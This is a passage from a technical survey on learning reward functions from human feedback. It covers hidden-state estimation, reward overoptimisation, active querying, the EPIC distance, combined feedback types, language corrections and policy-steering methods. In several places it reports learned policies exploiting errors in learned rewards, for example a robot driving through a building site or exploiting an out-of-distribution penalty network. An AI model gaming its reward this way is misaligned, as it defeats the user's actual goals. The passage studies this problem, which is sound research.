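The learning algorithm may also lack information that the judge has. Tien and colleagues repeated the feeding task with a reward network whose input left out the food. The trained robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded in 4% of runs. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of runs with the same information missing, so the robot didn't need that information to do the task, but the reward network needed it to learn the goal.

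An algorithm can try to infer what it can't see. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse a learner that estimates the hidden state at each step from noisy observations, using a model of the environment that may be slightly wrong. It then fits a reward to these estimates with the Bradley–Terry model. Their bound on the error of the learned reward has three parts:

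- a sampling error, which vanishes as the number of comparisons grows
- an error from the wrong model of the environment, which remains however many comparisons the user makes
- a bias from the penalty that keeps the fit stable when the data are uninformative

A wrong model distorts the estimate of the hidden state at every step, so the errors could build up over a long run. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that they stay bounded if

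α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_O) < 1

Here κ_P is the smallest overlap between the possible next states from any two current states under the same action, and κ_O is the corresponding overlap between observations. Both lie between 0 and 1. The average error in the estimated state is at most 1/(1 − α) times a bound on the error that the wrong model adds at each step. With κ_P = 0.8 and κ_O = 0.5, α is 0.5, so the average error is at most twice that bound. When κ_P is large, the next state depends little on the current one, so old errors fade quickly. The delivery robot's streets never rejoin, so κ_P is 0 and the guarantee doesn't apply.

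The designer needs more data about how the environment works to reduce the error from a wrong model. The learner can get this data from additional runs that nobody has to judge, and Zolnouri and Cayci prove that their estimation method improves with more such runs if it starts close enough to the truth. Additional runs don't solve the problem that Lang and colleagues describe, where the judge lacks the information.

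### Optimising away from the data

Even when judge and learner see everything, a reward can be accurate on average and badly wrong about something rare. Suppose the delivery robot's old policy takes each of the four usual trips about equally often, but one trip in 1,000 cuts through a building site, with a true return of −10. The learned reward is exactly right about the usual trips but gives the building-site trip a return of 5. Its average error over the old policy's trips is 15/1,000 = 0.015. But a robot that maximises this reward always drives through the building site, and earns a true return 13 points below the best trip's.

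A short calculation shows how small the average error has to be. Let J(π) be the true average return of a policy π and Ĵ(π) its average return under the learned reward. Let π\* be the best policy and π̂ the one that maximises Ĵ. Since Ĵ(π̂) is at least Ĵ(π\*),

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

Each bracket is an average error over the trips that one of these policies takes. If neither policy takes any trip more than C times as often as it appears in the data, and the average error on the data is ε, then each bracket is at most Cε and the loss is at most 2Cε. At the building site, C is 1,000, so the average error would have to be below 0.0005 to guarantee a loss of less than 1.

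For a fixed dataset that includes every possible trip, a small enough average error guarantees a good policy. But no single error level is small enough for every dataset, because the dangerous trip could always be rarer in the data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves general versions of both results and shows that similar problems persist when designers penalise a policy for departing from the one that produced the data.

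Developers of language models commonly use such a penalty. It changes the best policy to one that takes each trajectory with a probability proportional to

(probability under the old policy) × exp(learned return / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. The next table applies this formula to the delivery robot.

| Policy | Trips through the building site | Average learned return | Average true return |
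|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.1% | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| β = 1 | 1.9% | 2.54 | 2.26 |
| β = 0.5 | 15.9% | 3.19 | 0.80 |
| β = 0.25 | 92.1% | 4.84 | −8.98 |

Mild optimisation helps the user because the robot mostly shifts towards trips that are actually better. As the penalty weakens, the learned return keeps rising while the true return collapses. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that ordinary average error is therefore a poor measure of whether a learned reward will train a good policy. The relevant average gives exponentially more weight to trajectories with high rewards, and overestimating a trajectory's reward increases its weight further.

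Tien and colleagues measured this mismatch in the feeding task, using a distance between reward functions that ignores scale and potential shaping. On the training data, a reward learned from comparisons with mistakes was closer to the true reward than one learned from perfect comparisons (0.136 against 0.165). On the states that the robot visited during reinforcement learning, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130). Similarly, the reward learned by a larger network was closer to the true reward on the training data than the reward learned by a smaller one, but further from it during reinforcement learning. In both cases, a designer who chose the reward that was closer on the training data would have picked the worse one.

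### When a guarantee returns

With unlimited data and exact optimisation, a dataset that includes everything the policy might do can be enough. With limited data, how well the dataset covers that behaviour also matters. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that, for policies that learn from recorded behaviour, this coverage controls how far training errors carry over to the new policy.

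Pessimistic methods such as OPAC only need the data to cover the best policy. A delivery robot trained with such a method would avoid the building site because so few trips had gone through it.

A guarantee is also possible when the error in the Q-values is small. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves one for rewards learned from demonstrations, with a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The loss is at most a constant times the average error in the learned Q-values, provided that the data cover what the optimal policy visits and that this policy gives every action at least some minimum probability. The constant grows with the horizon. It also doubles if the penalty is halved or if the data cover the optimal policy's states and actions only a quarter as well.

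More comparisons of the old policy's trips help, but slowly. The user would have to judge about 10,000 of them to see the building site ten times, while ten trips by the newly trained robot would show it just as often. Feedback on the new policy is therefore far more efficient once the robot has gone wrong.

Reweighting old feedback costs less than collecting new feedback. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the first policy's answers can remain wrong for later policies even with unlimited data. The paper proposes retraining the reward model periodically, giving more weight to old answers that the current policy is more likely to produce. This improved results in summarisation and chatbot tasks. But reweighting can't supply evidence that the old data lack, such as trips through the building site if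 none were recorded.

Fresh feedback doesn't always fix the reward quickly either. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, added comparisons of them to the data, and updated both the reward and the policy. The reward's error on held-out comparisons stayed very low, but the policies stayed poor. They also tried penalising the robot for leaving the training data, using a network trained to recognise unfamiliar states and actions, but the robot learned to exploit that network's errors too. They call the first experiment preliminary, and the second tested only an estimated penalty, so neither shows that these remedies can't work. But both are reasons to test the trained policy directly, even when the learned reward predicts new comparisons well.

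## Which further feedback narrows the gap?

If two rewards would always lead the user to give the same feedback of one kind, more feedback of that kind can't show which reward is right. A designer can instead add another kind of feedback, show the user another environment, choose the questions more carefully, or let the user explain in words. Any of these helps only if it distinguishes between rewards that fit the existing feedback equally well.

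### Sources with different blind spots

Skalse and colleagues show that two sources together determine more than either alone when each resolves an ambiguity that the other leaves. In the delivery example, suppose the user scores the four whole trips and also scores each street by itself. The trip scores don't show how much of a trip's value comes from the street and how much from the door, and the street scores don't cover doors. Together they determine all six step rewards. For example, if the best trip is worth 3 and its quiet street is worth 2, its front door must be worth 1.

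Exact scores of every trip already show which trip an expert would take, so watching the expert adds no information. But a demonstration can add information to a perfect ranking of outcomes. In the earlier gamble between winning 11 and losing 10, an expert who gambles shows that the gamble is worth taking, which the ranking alone can't show.

Skalse and colleagues caution that most sources of feedback seem to leave similar ambiguity about the reward if the environment stays fixed. Exact scores of full runs, noisy comparisons of full runs and demonstrations by an imperfect expert all leave potential shaping undetermined. Combining them might still reduce the number of labels needed, but it wouldn't remove this ambiguity.

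### Several environments

When a change of environment makes a shaped reward fail, user feedback in the new environment can reveal the shaping. In the earlier case where customers collect parcels at the end of the street, one score for each of the two shortened trips determines both potentials.

Some changes reveal less. Suppose a diversion leads from the quiet street to the busy street's doors, and a street is worth the same wherever it leads. Scores for the diverted trips show that the two potentials are equal, but don't determine their value. If we added 1 to the value of both streets and subtracted 1 from the value of every door, the new values would still fit all the scores.

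A different discount factor can also separate the rewards. The shaped delivery rewards favour the busy street when γ is below 0.6, so an expert who discounts that heavily and still takes the quiet street rules them out.

Most of the theory concerns demonstrations. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that observing two agents with the same reward but suitably different environments or discount factors identifies that reward up to an added constant. The agents must behave somewhat randomly in a known way, so that the frequency of an action indicates how good it is. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easily checked condition that holds exactly when the experts' behaviour identifies the reward. Even when the condition fails, the experts' data may be enough to train an optimal agent for a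 new environment.

A learner that can choose its environments needs only a few. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that if the learner can set any transition probabilities, a logarithmic number of experiments recovers the reward as fully as theory allows. If it has to pick from a fixed list, repeatedly choosing the most informative environment is close to optimal. All of these results assume that the reward stays the same in every environment, which would be wrong for a user who cares about quiet streets only in their own neighbourhood.

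### Choosing the next question

In active querying, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and asks the question that it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. The expected reduction, called the information gain, is

H(w) − E[H(w | answer)]

where w stands for the unknown reward, H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and E averages over the possible answers.

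Suppose four descriptions of the delivery user are equally likely. The user prefers either the front or the back door. They value the quiet street at 2 and their preferred door at 1, or the street at 1 and the door at 2. The busy street and the other door are worth 0. The designer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. If the user follows the Bradley–Terry model, the possible questions have these expected gains:

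| Which trip is better? | Gain about the reward | Gain about the best trip |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet street, front door, or quiet street, back door | 0.32 bits | 0.29 bits |
| Quiet street, front door, or busy street, back door | 0.29 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Quiet street, back door, or busy street, front door | 0.29 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Quiet street, front door, or busy street, front door | 0.03 bits | 0 bits |

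The algorithm selects the first question. If the user picks the front door, the probability that they prefer front doors rises from 50% to 81%. The last question would provide almost no information because the predicted answer is the same under all four descriptions.

However, an unpredictable answer isn't always informative. If two trips are equally good under every description, the algorithm can't predict the user's answer, but only because the user chooses at random. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) points out that earlier methods looked for the questions whose answers were hardest to predict, without considering how hard they were for the user. Information gain accounts for both the algorithm's uncertainty and the user's, so it favours questions whose answers the algorithm can't predict but the user knows. In simulations and a user study, this produced easier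 questions and faster learning.

Computing the gain requires a distribution over rewards, which is hard to maintain when the reward model is a large neural network. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) introduces a way to sample plausible reward networks so that the same criterion can be used with large models.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) chooses the environment along with the question. Its algorithm draws several very different rewards from its current distribution, plans the best trajectory for each, and finds the most informative pair of trajectories. It repeats this in imagined environments, such as a street map with gravel in place of grass, and shows the user the most informative pair overall.

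In a study of CRED, 25 people answered six questions per task. In a delivery task where the robot was supposed to avoid asphalt, the learned reward had a median correlation of 0.78 with the intended one, compared with 0.57 for random routes in random environments and 0.38 for a method that stayed in one environment. Participants also found CRED's questions easier. In the simulated delivery task, though, random routes in random environments were about as accurate as CRED, so simply varying the environment may account for much of the benefit. The researchers also told participants what to prefer and gave the algorithm the list of relevant features. With a real customer, the algorithm might not have a feature for what the customer cares about.

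### Learning only what the decision needs

Suppose the delivery user has made clear that they prefer the front door, but the two ways of weighing street against door remain equally likely. Asking them to choose between the quiet street with the back door and the busy street with the front door would yield 0.16 bits about the reward. Their answer couldn't change the robot's route, because the quiet street with the front door is best either way. It would matter only if the robot later had to choose between the quiet street and the front door.

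*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) builds a method on this distinction. The method finds the two plausibly optimal policies whose difference in return is most uncertain, then selects the question that reveals most about that difference. In the paper's example, a robot with four moves gathers food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. Both plausibly optimal routes collect a cherry and neither reaches a pear, so the robot asks only about the apple and the corn, two questions instead of four.

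If someone later moved the walls and the pear came within reach, the robot would have no information about the pear. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal et al., 2024) addresses this kind of change by letting the designer specify what the reward has to get right, such as the ranking of trajectories in the place where the robot will work. Its algorithm favors questions whose answers should leave the remaining plausible rewards in agreement on this. In one simulation, it asked about one robot arm's feeding motions to learn a reward for a different arm. It did better than ordinary information gain, which treats every parameter as equally important. A program answered the questions in these tests.

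### Measuring how close a reward is

A designer who needs the reward itself also needs a way to check it that isn't misled by harmless differences. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the EPIC distance, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. The first step is to remove potential shaping by replacing each reward R with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

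where E averages over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If shaping lowers the reward for every step out of state s, it lowers the average R(s, A, S′) equally, and the subtraction cancels the change. The second step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of steps. The distance is then

√((1 − ρ) / 2)

It is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping, scale or a constant, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards, and 1 for opposite ones.

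A small distance limits how much a policy can lose by optimising the learned reward, even in a new environment. The loss is at most the distance times 16K/(1 − γ) times a measure of the true reward's size, where K is the largest ratio of how often the optimal policies take a step to how often the collection contains it. With γ = 0.9, this factor is at least 160, so a moderate distance guarantees little. A large distance doesn't prove that a policy is bad either. Gleave and colleagues note that if actions have no effect on what happens next, every policy does equally well whatever the reward. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that removing the shaping requires evaluating the learned reward on steps unlike its training data, where its values may be inaccurate.

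### Combining four kinds of feedback

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, combine comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, in which a supervisor halts an agent that is doing badly. One network predicts a reward for each step and how uncertain that reward is. Each kind of feedback has its own rule for how it depends on the reward:

- Comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- A demonstrator chooses actions with higher Q-values more often.
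- A rating depends on which of several cut-off points the return exceeds.
- A stop becomes more likely as recent bad decisions add up.

The algorithm fits the network to all the feedback at once. The designer doesn't have to decide how many comparisons a demonstration is worth, because the rules imply it. Averaging four separately learned rewards worked less well, scoring 55 against 100 in one grid world. Baur and colleagues attribute this to differences in scale and shaping between the separate rewards.

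In their main test, each kind of feedback came in a fixed amount, so combinations received more feedback in total. Using all four kinds gave scores of 95 to 100 in three grid worlds, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly optimal. The researchers then fixed the total at 64 pieces of feedback and searched for the best way to divide them:

| Grid world | Best single kind | Best pair | All four |
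|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 61.6 (ratings) | 99.1 (demonstrations and ratings) | 61.9 |
| Sparse reward | 70.0 (comparisons) | 88.2 (demonstrations and ratings) | 52.9 |
| Trap | 74.5 (comparisons) | 75.5 (comparisons and ratings) | 46.3 |

Some pairs therefore complement each other, but in these grids, spreading a small budget over all four kinds of feedback did no better than choosing one good kind, and sometimes did much worse. In a harder task, landing a simulated spacecraft, all four together scored 112.4 and demonstrations alone scored 115.7. The budget counted a demonstration and a comparison each as one piece of feedback, although a person might need far longer to give a demonstration.

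The learned reward closest to the true one didn't always train the best policy. In the main test on the sparse grid, combining comparisons with ratings gave the smallest EPIC distance, 0.380, but a policy score of only 82.3. Combining demonstrations with ratings gave the largest distance, 0.520, and a score of 94.1. With equal budgets on the trap grid, all four kinds of feedback together gave the smallest distance, 0.478, and one of the lowest scores. EPIC averages over many steps, while a policy can fail because of an error at a few important ones. A designer therefore has to choose the measure that fits the purpose, as with active querying.

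Combining several kinds of feedback can also protect against errors in one of them. The researchers made one source much noisier than the algorithm assumed. On the cliff and sparse grids, the full combination kept at least 90% of its score when the noisy source was comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38% to 50% when it was demonstrations. Programs generated all the feedback, so it is unclear how well this would protect against human errors, which may affect several sources in the same way.

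### Adding words

Words can separate features that always occur together, as the stated reasons did in the cube experiments by Hwang and colleagues. Physical corrections can also change several features at once. A driver who steers away from a traffic cone also changes lane and may move closer to a puddle, and an algorithm given only the steering changes its estimate for all three. *QuickLAP*, by Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, lets the driver add a phrase such as "Stay away from the cones!"

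A language model reads the phrase together with a description of the correction. For each feature it estimates whether the phrase concerns it, how much its weight in the reward should change, and how confident that estimate is. The new weight is

old weight + (σ²·ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

Here ΔΦ is how much the correction changed the feature, and μ is the change in the weight that the language model suggests. σ² is small when the language model is confident, and Λ is large when the phrase doesn't concern the feature. When σ² is close to zero, the weight changes by μ. The driver's words then identify the cone, but the language model supplies the number for how much the cone matters. Abi Nader and colleagues assume these numbers are right on average.

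In a simulated drive past a cone and a puddle, adding language to the physical correction reduced the error in the learned weights from 0.59 to 0.08. With 15 non-expert drivers, the error fell only from 0.58 to 0.46. These drivers often said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't match any feature the system used. When the update used the language model's suggestion but not the steering, the error was 0.57, so the physical correction mattered more with real people than in simulation. One participant said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle by mistake, and the combined method avoided learning the wrong preference from the steering.

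Amin, Dennler and Bobu's *GIFT*, by contrast, doesn't require the user to say anything. It gives a language model descriptions of the user's demonstrations alongside behaviour the user didn't prefer, and asks what intent explains the difference. If the user packed a paintbrush, the answer might be "pack art supplies". When the robot later meets new objects, the language model decides which ones serve the same intent. The robot then treats modelling clay as if it were the paintbrush and ignores a toothbrush, without retraining its reward.

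Across four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, this method was better than matching objects by appearance or by name at predicting which of two trajectories the person would prefer. The advantage over the next-best method was about 20% in the two harder tasks and 7% in the other two. The tasks involved familiar categories such as art supplies and valuables, for which a language model's common sense is likely to be right.

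But the demonstrations alone don't establish the category. Packing a paintbrush is also consistent with "set aside painting supplies", in which case the clay should stay behind. If the language model chooses between these intents, it does so from its general knowledge, not from anything the user provided. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that it may pick the wrong level of generality, and that their system doesn't yet abstain when it is uncertain. They suggest asking the user further questions. Here it would be enough to ask whether the clay should go in the bag.

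## How can a policy be steered without a complete reward?

A user who already has a working agent may not need a better reward function. Several methods use feedback only to adjust what a designer has already built. They can leave much of the reward unknown because the existing policy already determines many behaviors that the user would otherwise have to specify through feedback. But whoever trained the policy chose those behaviors, and the user may disagree with some of them.

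### Blending two policies

Dynamic policy fusion, the method of Palattuparambil and colleagues, combines the policy an agent has learned for its task with a second policy that reflects the user's intent. It has five steps:

1. The user scores trajectories that the agent stored while it was learning the task.
2. RUDDER's recurrent network learns to predict the scores. In any state, its prediction for each possible action serves as an intent Q-value, Q′.
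3. The agent turns its task Q-values and the intent Q-values into two policies.
4. It multiplies the two probabilities of each action, takes the square root, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
5. During a run, it weakens the intent policy once its actions have served the preference well enough, and strengthens it when they haven't.

The agent doesn't have to act in its environment again to learn the preference, since the stored trajectories supply all the data.

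The third step gives each action the probability

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/T)

where T is a number called the temperature. A low temperature puts almost all the probability on the best action, and a high one makes the probabilities nearly equal. The fused policy is then

π_fused(a|s) = √(π_task(a|s) · π_intent(a|s)) / Z

where Z is the sum of the square roots over all actions. Suppose a delivery robot trained for speed reaches a junction with three exits, and its user prefers quiet:

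| Exit | Task policy | Intent policy | Product | Square root | Fused policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast road | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.245 | 0.29 |
| Quiet road | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.490 | 0.59 |
| Long detour | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.12 |

The task policy makes the quiet road half as likely as the fast one, but the intent policy makes it eight times as likely, so the quiet road is more likely overall.

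With the square root, fusing a policy with itself leaves it unchanged. Without it, fusing (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) with itself would give (0.78, 0.20, 0.02), although the user wanted no change. But the square root never changes which action is most probable, and the agent always took that action in the experiments, so the results can't show whether the square root helps.

### Why blending differs from planning

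Taking the logarithm of the fused policy shows what the agent maximises:

log π_fused(a|s) = ½ [Q(s, a)/T_task + Q′(s, a)/T_intent] + a term that is the same for every action

Fusion therefore averages the two Q-values after dividing each by its temperature. The ratio of the temperatures sets how much the task counts relative to the preference. In one experiment the task temperature was 0.4 and the intent temperature ranged from 1 to 10, so one unit of task reward counted as much as 2.5 to 25 units of the user's score.

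Adding two Q-values can lead to a different choice than planning for both objectives, because each Q-value is calculated as if later actions served only its own objective. Suppose one street leads to a fork. The left turn earns 10 points for speed and none for quiet, and the right turn earns none for speed and 10 for quiet. Another street has no fork and earns 7 points for each. The first street has a Q-value of 10 for speed, based on a left turn, and 10 for quiet, based on a right turn. With equal temperatures, fusion compares 20 with 14 and takes the first street. But the robot can make only one turn, so that street is worth 10. An agent that planned for the sum of the two objectives would take the second street and earn 14.

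RUDDER's Q-values describe how the stored trajectories continued, which reduces this error but doesn't remove it. If the stored trips took each turn half the time, the Q-value for quiet would be 5, and the first street would still score higher under fusion, by 15 to 14. The error disappears when the same continuation is best for both objectives.

### How much is enough

With fixed temperatures, the intent policy can dominate the agent's behaviour. Palattuparambil and colleagues describe a user who wants the agent to pass through a checkpoint on its way to a target. The intent policy favours the checkpoint in every state, so the agent may keep returning there and never reach the target.

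Their remedy is to keep a running total, g, of how well the agent has served the preference. For each action, they take the step reward that RUDDER infers from the scores and subtract the average of that reward over all the actions available. This leaves Q′(s, a) minus the average Q′ in that state, so g rises when the agent picks better actions than a random choice would and falls when it picks worse ones. The intent temperature is

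T_intent = max(T_min, T_max / (1 + exp(−(g − η))))

where η is a threshold that the designer sets. With T_min = 1, T_max = 10 and η = 0, the temperature starts at 5, drops to 1 when g is −3, and climbs to 9.5 when g is 3. At the junction above, quadrupling the intent temperature would flatten the intent policy to about (0.27, 0.46, 0.27) and change the fused policy to (0.43, 0.39, 0.18). The robot would then take the fast road again.

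The user's scores don't show how much of the preferred behavior is enough. In the experiments, a trajectory's score was the number of times it met the preference, so an agent that stayed at the checkpoint for the whole run scored highest. A user who wanted that would have given the same scores as one who wanted a single visit on the way to the target. The method suits the second user because its designers assumed that the task still matters and that a preference can be fully satisfied.

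### Results in three simulated tasks

In the first task, an agent had 20 steps to reach a target on a small map. The simulated user wanted it to visit one region, avoid another, or do both. The researchers compared dynamic fusion with the task policy, the intent policy, fusion at a fixed temperature, and an agent retrained on an equally weighted sum of the task reward and RUDDER's step rewards.

| Policy | Visit a region: average visits | Visit a region: target reached | Visit one, avoid another: average visits | Visit one, avoid another: target reached |
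|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 0.09 | 100% | 0.05 | 100% |
| Intent policy alone | 6.55 | 0.6% | 2.79 | 0.7% |
| Retrained on weighted sum | 9.58 | 0% | 0.19 | 39.6% |
| Fusion, fixed temperature | 3.79 | 60.2% | 1.12 | 89.4% |
| Dynamic fusion | 1.46 | 100% | 0.27 | 100% |

Fixed fusion failed as expected, by returning to the preferred region instead of going to the target, even though the researchers had chosen its best temperature, 5. At a temperature of 1, it reached the target in only 28.4% of runs in the first setting. When the user only wanted to avoid a region, fixed and dynamic fusion did equally well, which makes sense because an agent can avoid a region and still head for the target.

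Dynamic fusion always reached the target but didn't always satisfy the user. When the user wanted it to visit one region and avoid another, it averaged 0.27 visits to the preferred region, so at least 73% of its runs never went there.

The retrained agent's failure is weak evidence against planning for a combined objective. If that objective is an equally weighted sum and the agent collects points for every visit, staying in the region may be optimal. The agent also had to learn from stored trajectories alone.

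The second task was driving on a motorway for 50 steps, with points for speed and a penalty for collisions.

| Policy | Avoid a lane: steps in it | Avoid a lane: task score | Prefer a lane: steps in it | Prefer a lane: task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 10.6 | 39.6 | 10.9 | 40.3 |
| Intent policy alone | 0.0 | 18.4 | 31.8 | 28.5 |
| Retrained on weighted sum | 5.8 | 37.4 | 11.6 | 38.1 |
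| Dynamic fusion | 0.2 | 38.8 | 29.9 | 39.3 |

Here dynamic fusion followed the preference almost as closely as the intent policy did, with little loss in task performance. When avoiding a lane, it averaged 0.09 collisions per run, against 0.73 for the intent policy. Palattuparambil and colleagues list these results under η = 0, but they report the same numbers for η = 2 in their test of different thresholds. With η = 0 in that test, the agent spent 25.1 steps in the preferred lane, still far more than the task policy did.

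The results depended heavily on the designer's settings. When the user preferred one lane and disliked another, raising T_max from 5 to 25 cut the time in the preferred lane from 21.5 steps to 9.5, less than the task policy spent there without any feedback. The weighted-sum agent was just as sensitive. Changing its weight raised its time in the preferred lane from 11.6 steps to 23.7, so part of dynamic fusion's lead came from a poor choice of weight for the weighted-sum agent. The researchers set dynamic fusion's own parameters by trial and error, which requires someone who can check whether the resulting behaviour suits the user.

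In the third task, the video game Pong, the user wanted the paddle to stay in a certain area. Dynamic fusion kept it there 55.6% of the time, compared with 8% for the task policy, but its average score was lower, at 0.48 compared with 0.57. The simulated user rated stretches of 50 steps because a full game could last 1,000. The researchers tested fixed fusion only on the map, so the other two tasks don't show whether changing the temperature was necessary.

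### Perfect users and a limited guarantee

The simulated user added a point for each wanted event and subtracted one for each unwanted event, and the network learned each preference from 2,000 of these scores. At the 14 ratings a minute that White and colleagues measured for short clips, a person would need nearly two and a half hours to give that many, and would probably get tired and less consistent. Palattuparambil and colleagues report that performance dropped with fewer scores, and they haven't tested noisy ones. The method requires a fixed list of actions and assumes that the preference doesn't change.

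The fused policy provably can't move arbitrarily far from the task policy in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The proof assumes that the task and intent Q-values differ by less than ε for every state and action, and that the temperatures differ by less than δ. The bound grows with ε and δ, so it is reassuring mainly when the user already wants roughly what the task policy does. In the map task, the temperatures could differ by as much as 9.6.

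A simpler bound follows from the formula for fusion:

KL(task, fused) = ½ KL(task, intent) + log Z

Since Z is never greater than 1, the fused policy is at most half as far from the task policy as the intent policy is. At the junction, the fused policy's distance is 0.21 and the intent policy's is 0.78. Neither bound limits how much worse the agent can do at its task, because a single changed action can cause a crash. The bounds also apply to an agent that samples its actions from the fused policy, whereas an agent that always takes the most probable action switches completely from the fast road to the quiet one.

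### Steering a robot while it acts

A user who is present while a robot works can show it what they want instead of scoring old runs. In *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a user can click a point in the camera image, sketch a path, or push the robot's arm. The policy stays frozen and was learned from human demonstrations, so neither it nor the user's input involves a reward function.

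The policy is a diffusion model, which starts with a random trajectory and removes the noise in many small steps until a usable plan remains. For clicks and sketches, the method measures how far a plan is from what the user indicated, and nudges the plan closer at each step. Simple nudging, or guided diffusion, roughly adds the demonstrators' behaviour and the user's wishes together, and can produce plans that no demonstrator would have followed. Wang and colleagues propose stochastic sampling, which repeats the refinement several times at each noise level. This comes closer to sampling from the product

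(probability of the plan under the policy) × exp(−distance from the user's input)

so a plan has to be plausible and close to the input at once. Policy fusion also multiplies, but one action at a time. Multiplying over whole plans avoids the error at the fork, at least as far ahead as the plan reaches, because no single plan can turn both left and right.

In a simulated maze, the researchers steered the policy with sketches, some of which went through walls. Without steering, the average distance between plan and sketch was 0.28, and 1% of plans hit a wall. Guided diffusion reduced the distance to 0.18 but raised collisions to 6%. Stochastic sampling reduced the distance to 0.12 and kept collisions at 1%.

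The method did less well on a real robot in a toy kitchen, where the policy had learned from 60 demonstrations of putting a bowl in the microwave and 60 of putting it in the sink. Users watched the robot begin one action and tried to switch it to another.

| Steering | Robot attempted the intended action | Robot succeeded at whatever it attempted | Intended action and success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 90% | 34% |
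| Click, guided diffusion | 37% | 82% | 32% |
| Click, stochastic sampling | 71% | 73% | 55% |
| Pushing the arm | 89% | 37% | 30% |

Pushing the arm conveyed the user's intent most reliably, but it often left the robot in positions unlike any in its demonstrations, where it then failed. A method that followed the user's input less closely produced the result the user wanted most often.

Choosing among sampled plans is safer than guiding the diffusion that generates them, but more limited. When a simulated robot stacked blocks, picking the sampled plan nearest to the user's sketch never caused a failure, but only 33% of attempts went for the intended block, often because no sampled plan did. With guidance at every diffusion step, 86% went for the intended block, but only 15% of attempts succeeded at all. With guidance only in the first half of the steps, 83% went for the intended block and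 84% succeeded. The early steps seem to determine which block the robot goes for, and the later ones whether the movement works.

Wang and colleagues leave a formal user study to future work. Their method also doesn't learn anything lasting about the user, so the user has to intervene again the next time the robot picks the wrong action.

### Steering from scored trajectories

Scores can also change a policy directly, with no reward model or second policy in between. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) describes a way to do this for a policy that is a neural network. For each action in a scored trajectory, the method calculates how a small change in the network's internal activity would have made that action more likely. It weights each such change by how far the score was above or below average, and takes the mean:

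v = average of (G − b) · ∇ log π(a|o)

Here G is the score from that step onwards, b is a baseline such as the average score, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to h, the network's internal activity when it observes o. While the agent acts, the method replaces h with h + αv. The designer can strengthen the change by raising α or remove it by setting α to zero.

If the user gives only one score per run, every action in the run can receive the whole score. The updates for actions that are equally common in good and bad runs then roughly cancel, while an action found mainly in good runs becomes more likely. This assigns credit crudely, but it doesn't require dividing the score among steps.

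In a small grid with an upper and a lower route to the same goal, the original policy took the upper route 43% of the time. Steering with 20 scored runs raised this to 82%, and reversing the steering vector sent the agent along the lower route 83% of the time. Continuing to train the whole network did slightly better, reaching 86% for the upper route and 92% for the lower. Steering worked about as well with a single demonstration of each route. More data didn't reliably help. In a separate test, the agent took the intended route 86% of the time with 20 runs, 72% with 32 and 85% with 64.

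Existing steering methods left the share between 41% and 49%. Most of them compare the network's internal activity in good and bad runs. But a network whose only input is the agent's current position has the same activity at the junction in both kinds of run. The activity differs only after the agent has chosen, so the comparison captures where the agent went but not what caused the choice.

Poupart and colleagues next tested whether separate adjustments can be combined. They took a network that predicts human players' chess moves and fitted one vector for each of three tactics, using 40 puzzles per tactic. A single vector multiplied the probability of the correct move by about 1.5 on average, and all three together multiplied it by about 2.2. The three vectors have 1,152 parameters in total, compared with 663,552 for retraining the same layers. However, each vector had been scaled to change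 the policy by a KL divergence of about 0.1, and together they changed it by 0.69, so limiting each adjustment doesn't limit their combined effect in any simple way.

Football simulations gave mixed results. Steering one team towards passing raised its completed passes from 6.0 to 29.8 per match, with wide variation between matches. Its average goal difference went from +0.2 to −0.4, too small a change to interpret over so few matches. But in another test with different fitting data, steering for passes cut a second team's completed passes from 70.2 to 28.2, and steering for shots cut a third team's from 23.6 to 15.2. One difficulty is that the method adds the same vector in every situation. The researchers also consider the choice of fitting data a central problem. If the data came from a different policy, the method corrects for differences in the actions that policy chose but not in the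 situations it reached.

### Repairing a reward that already exists

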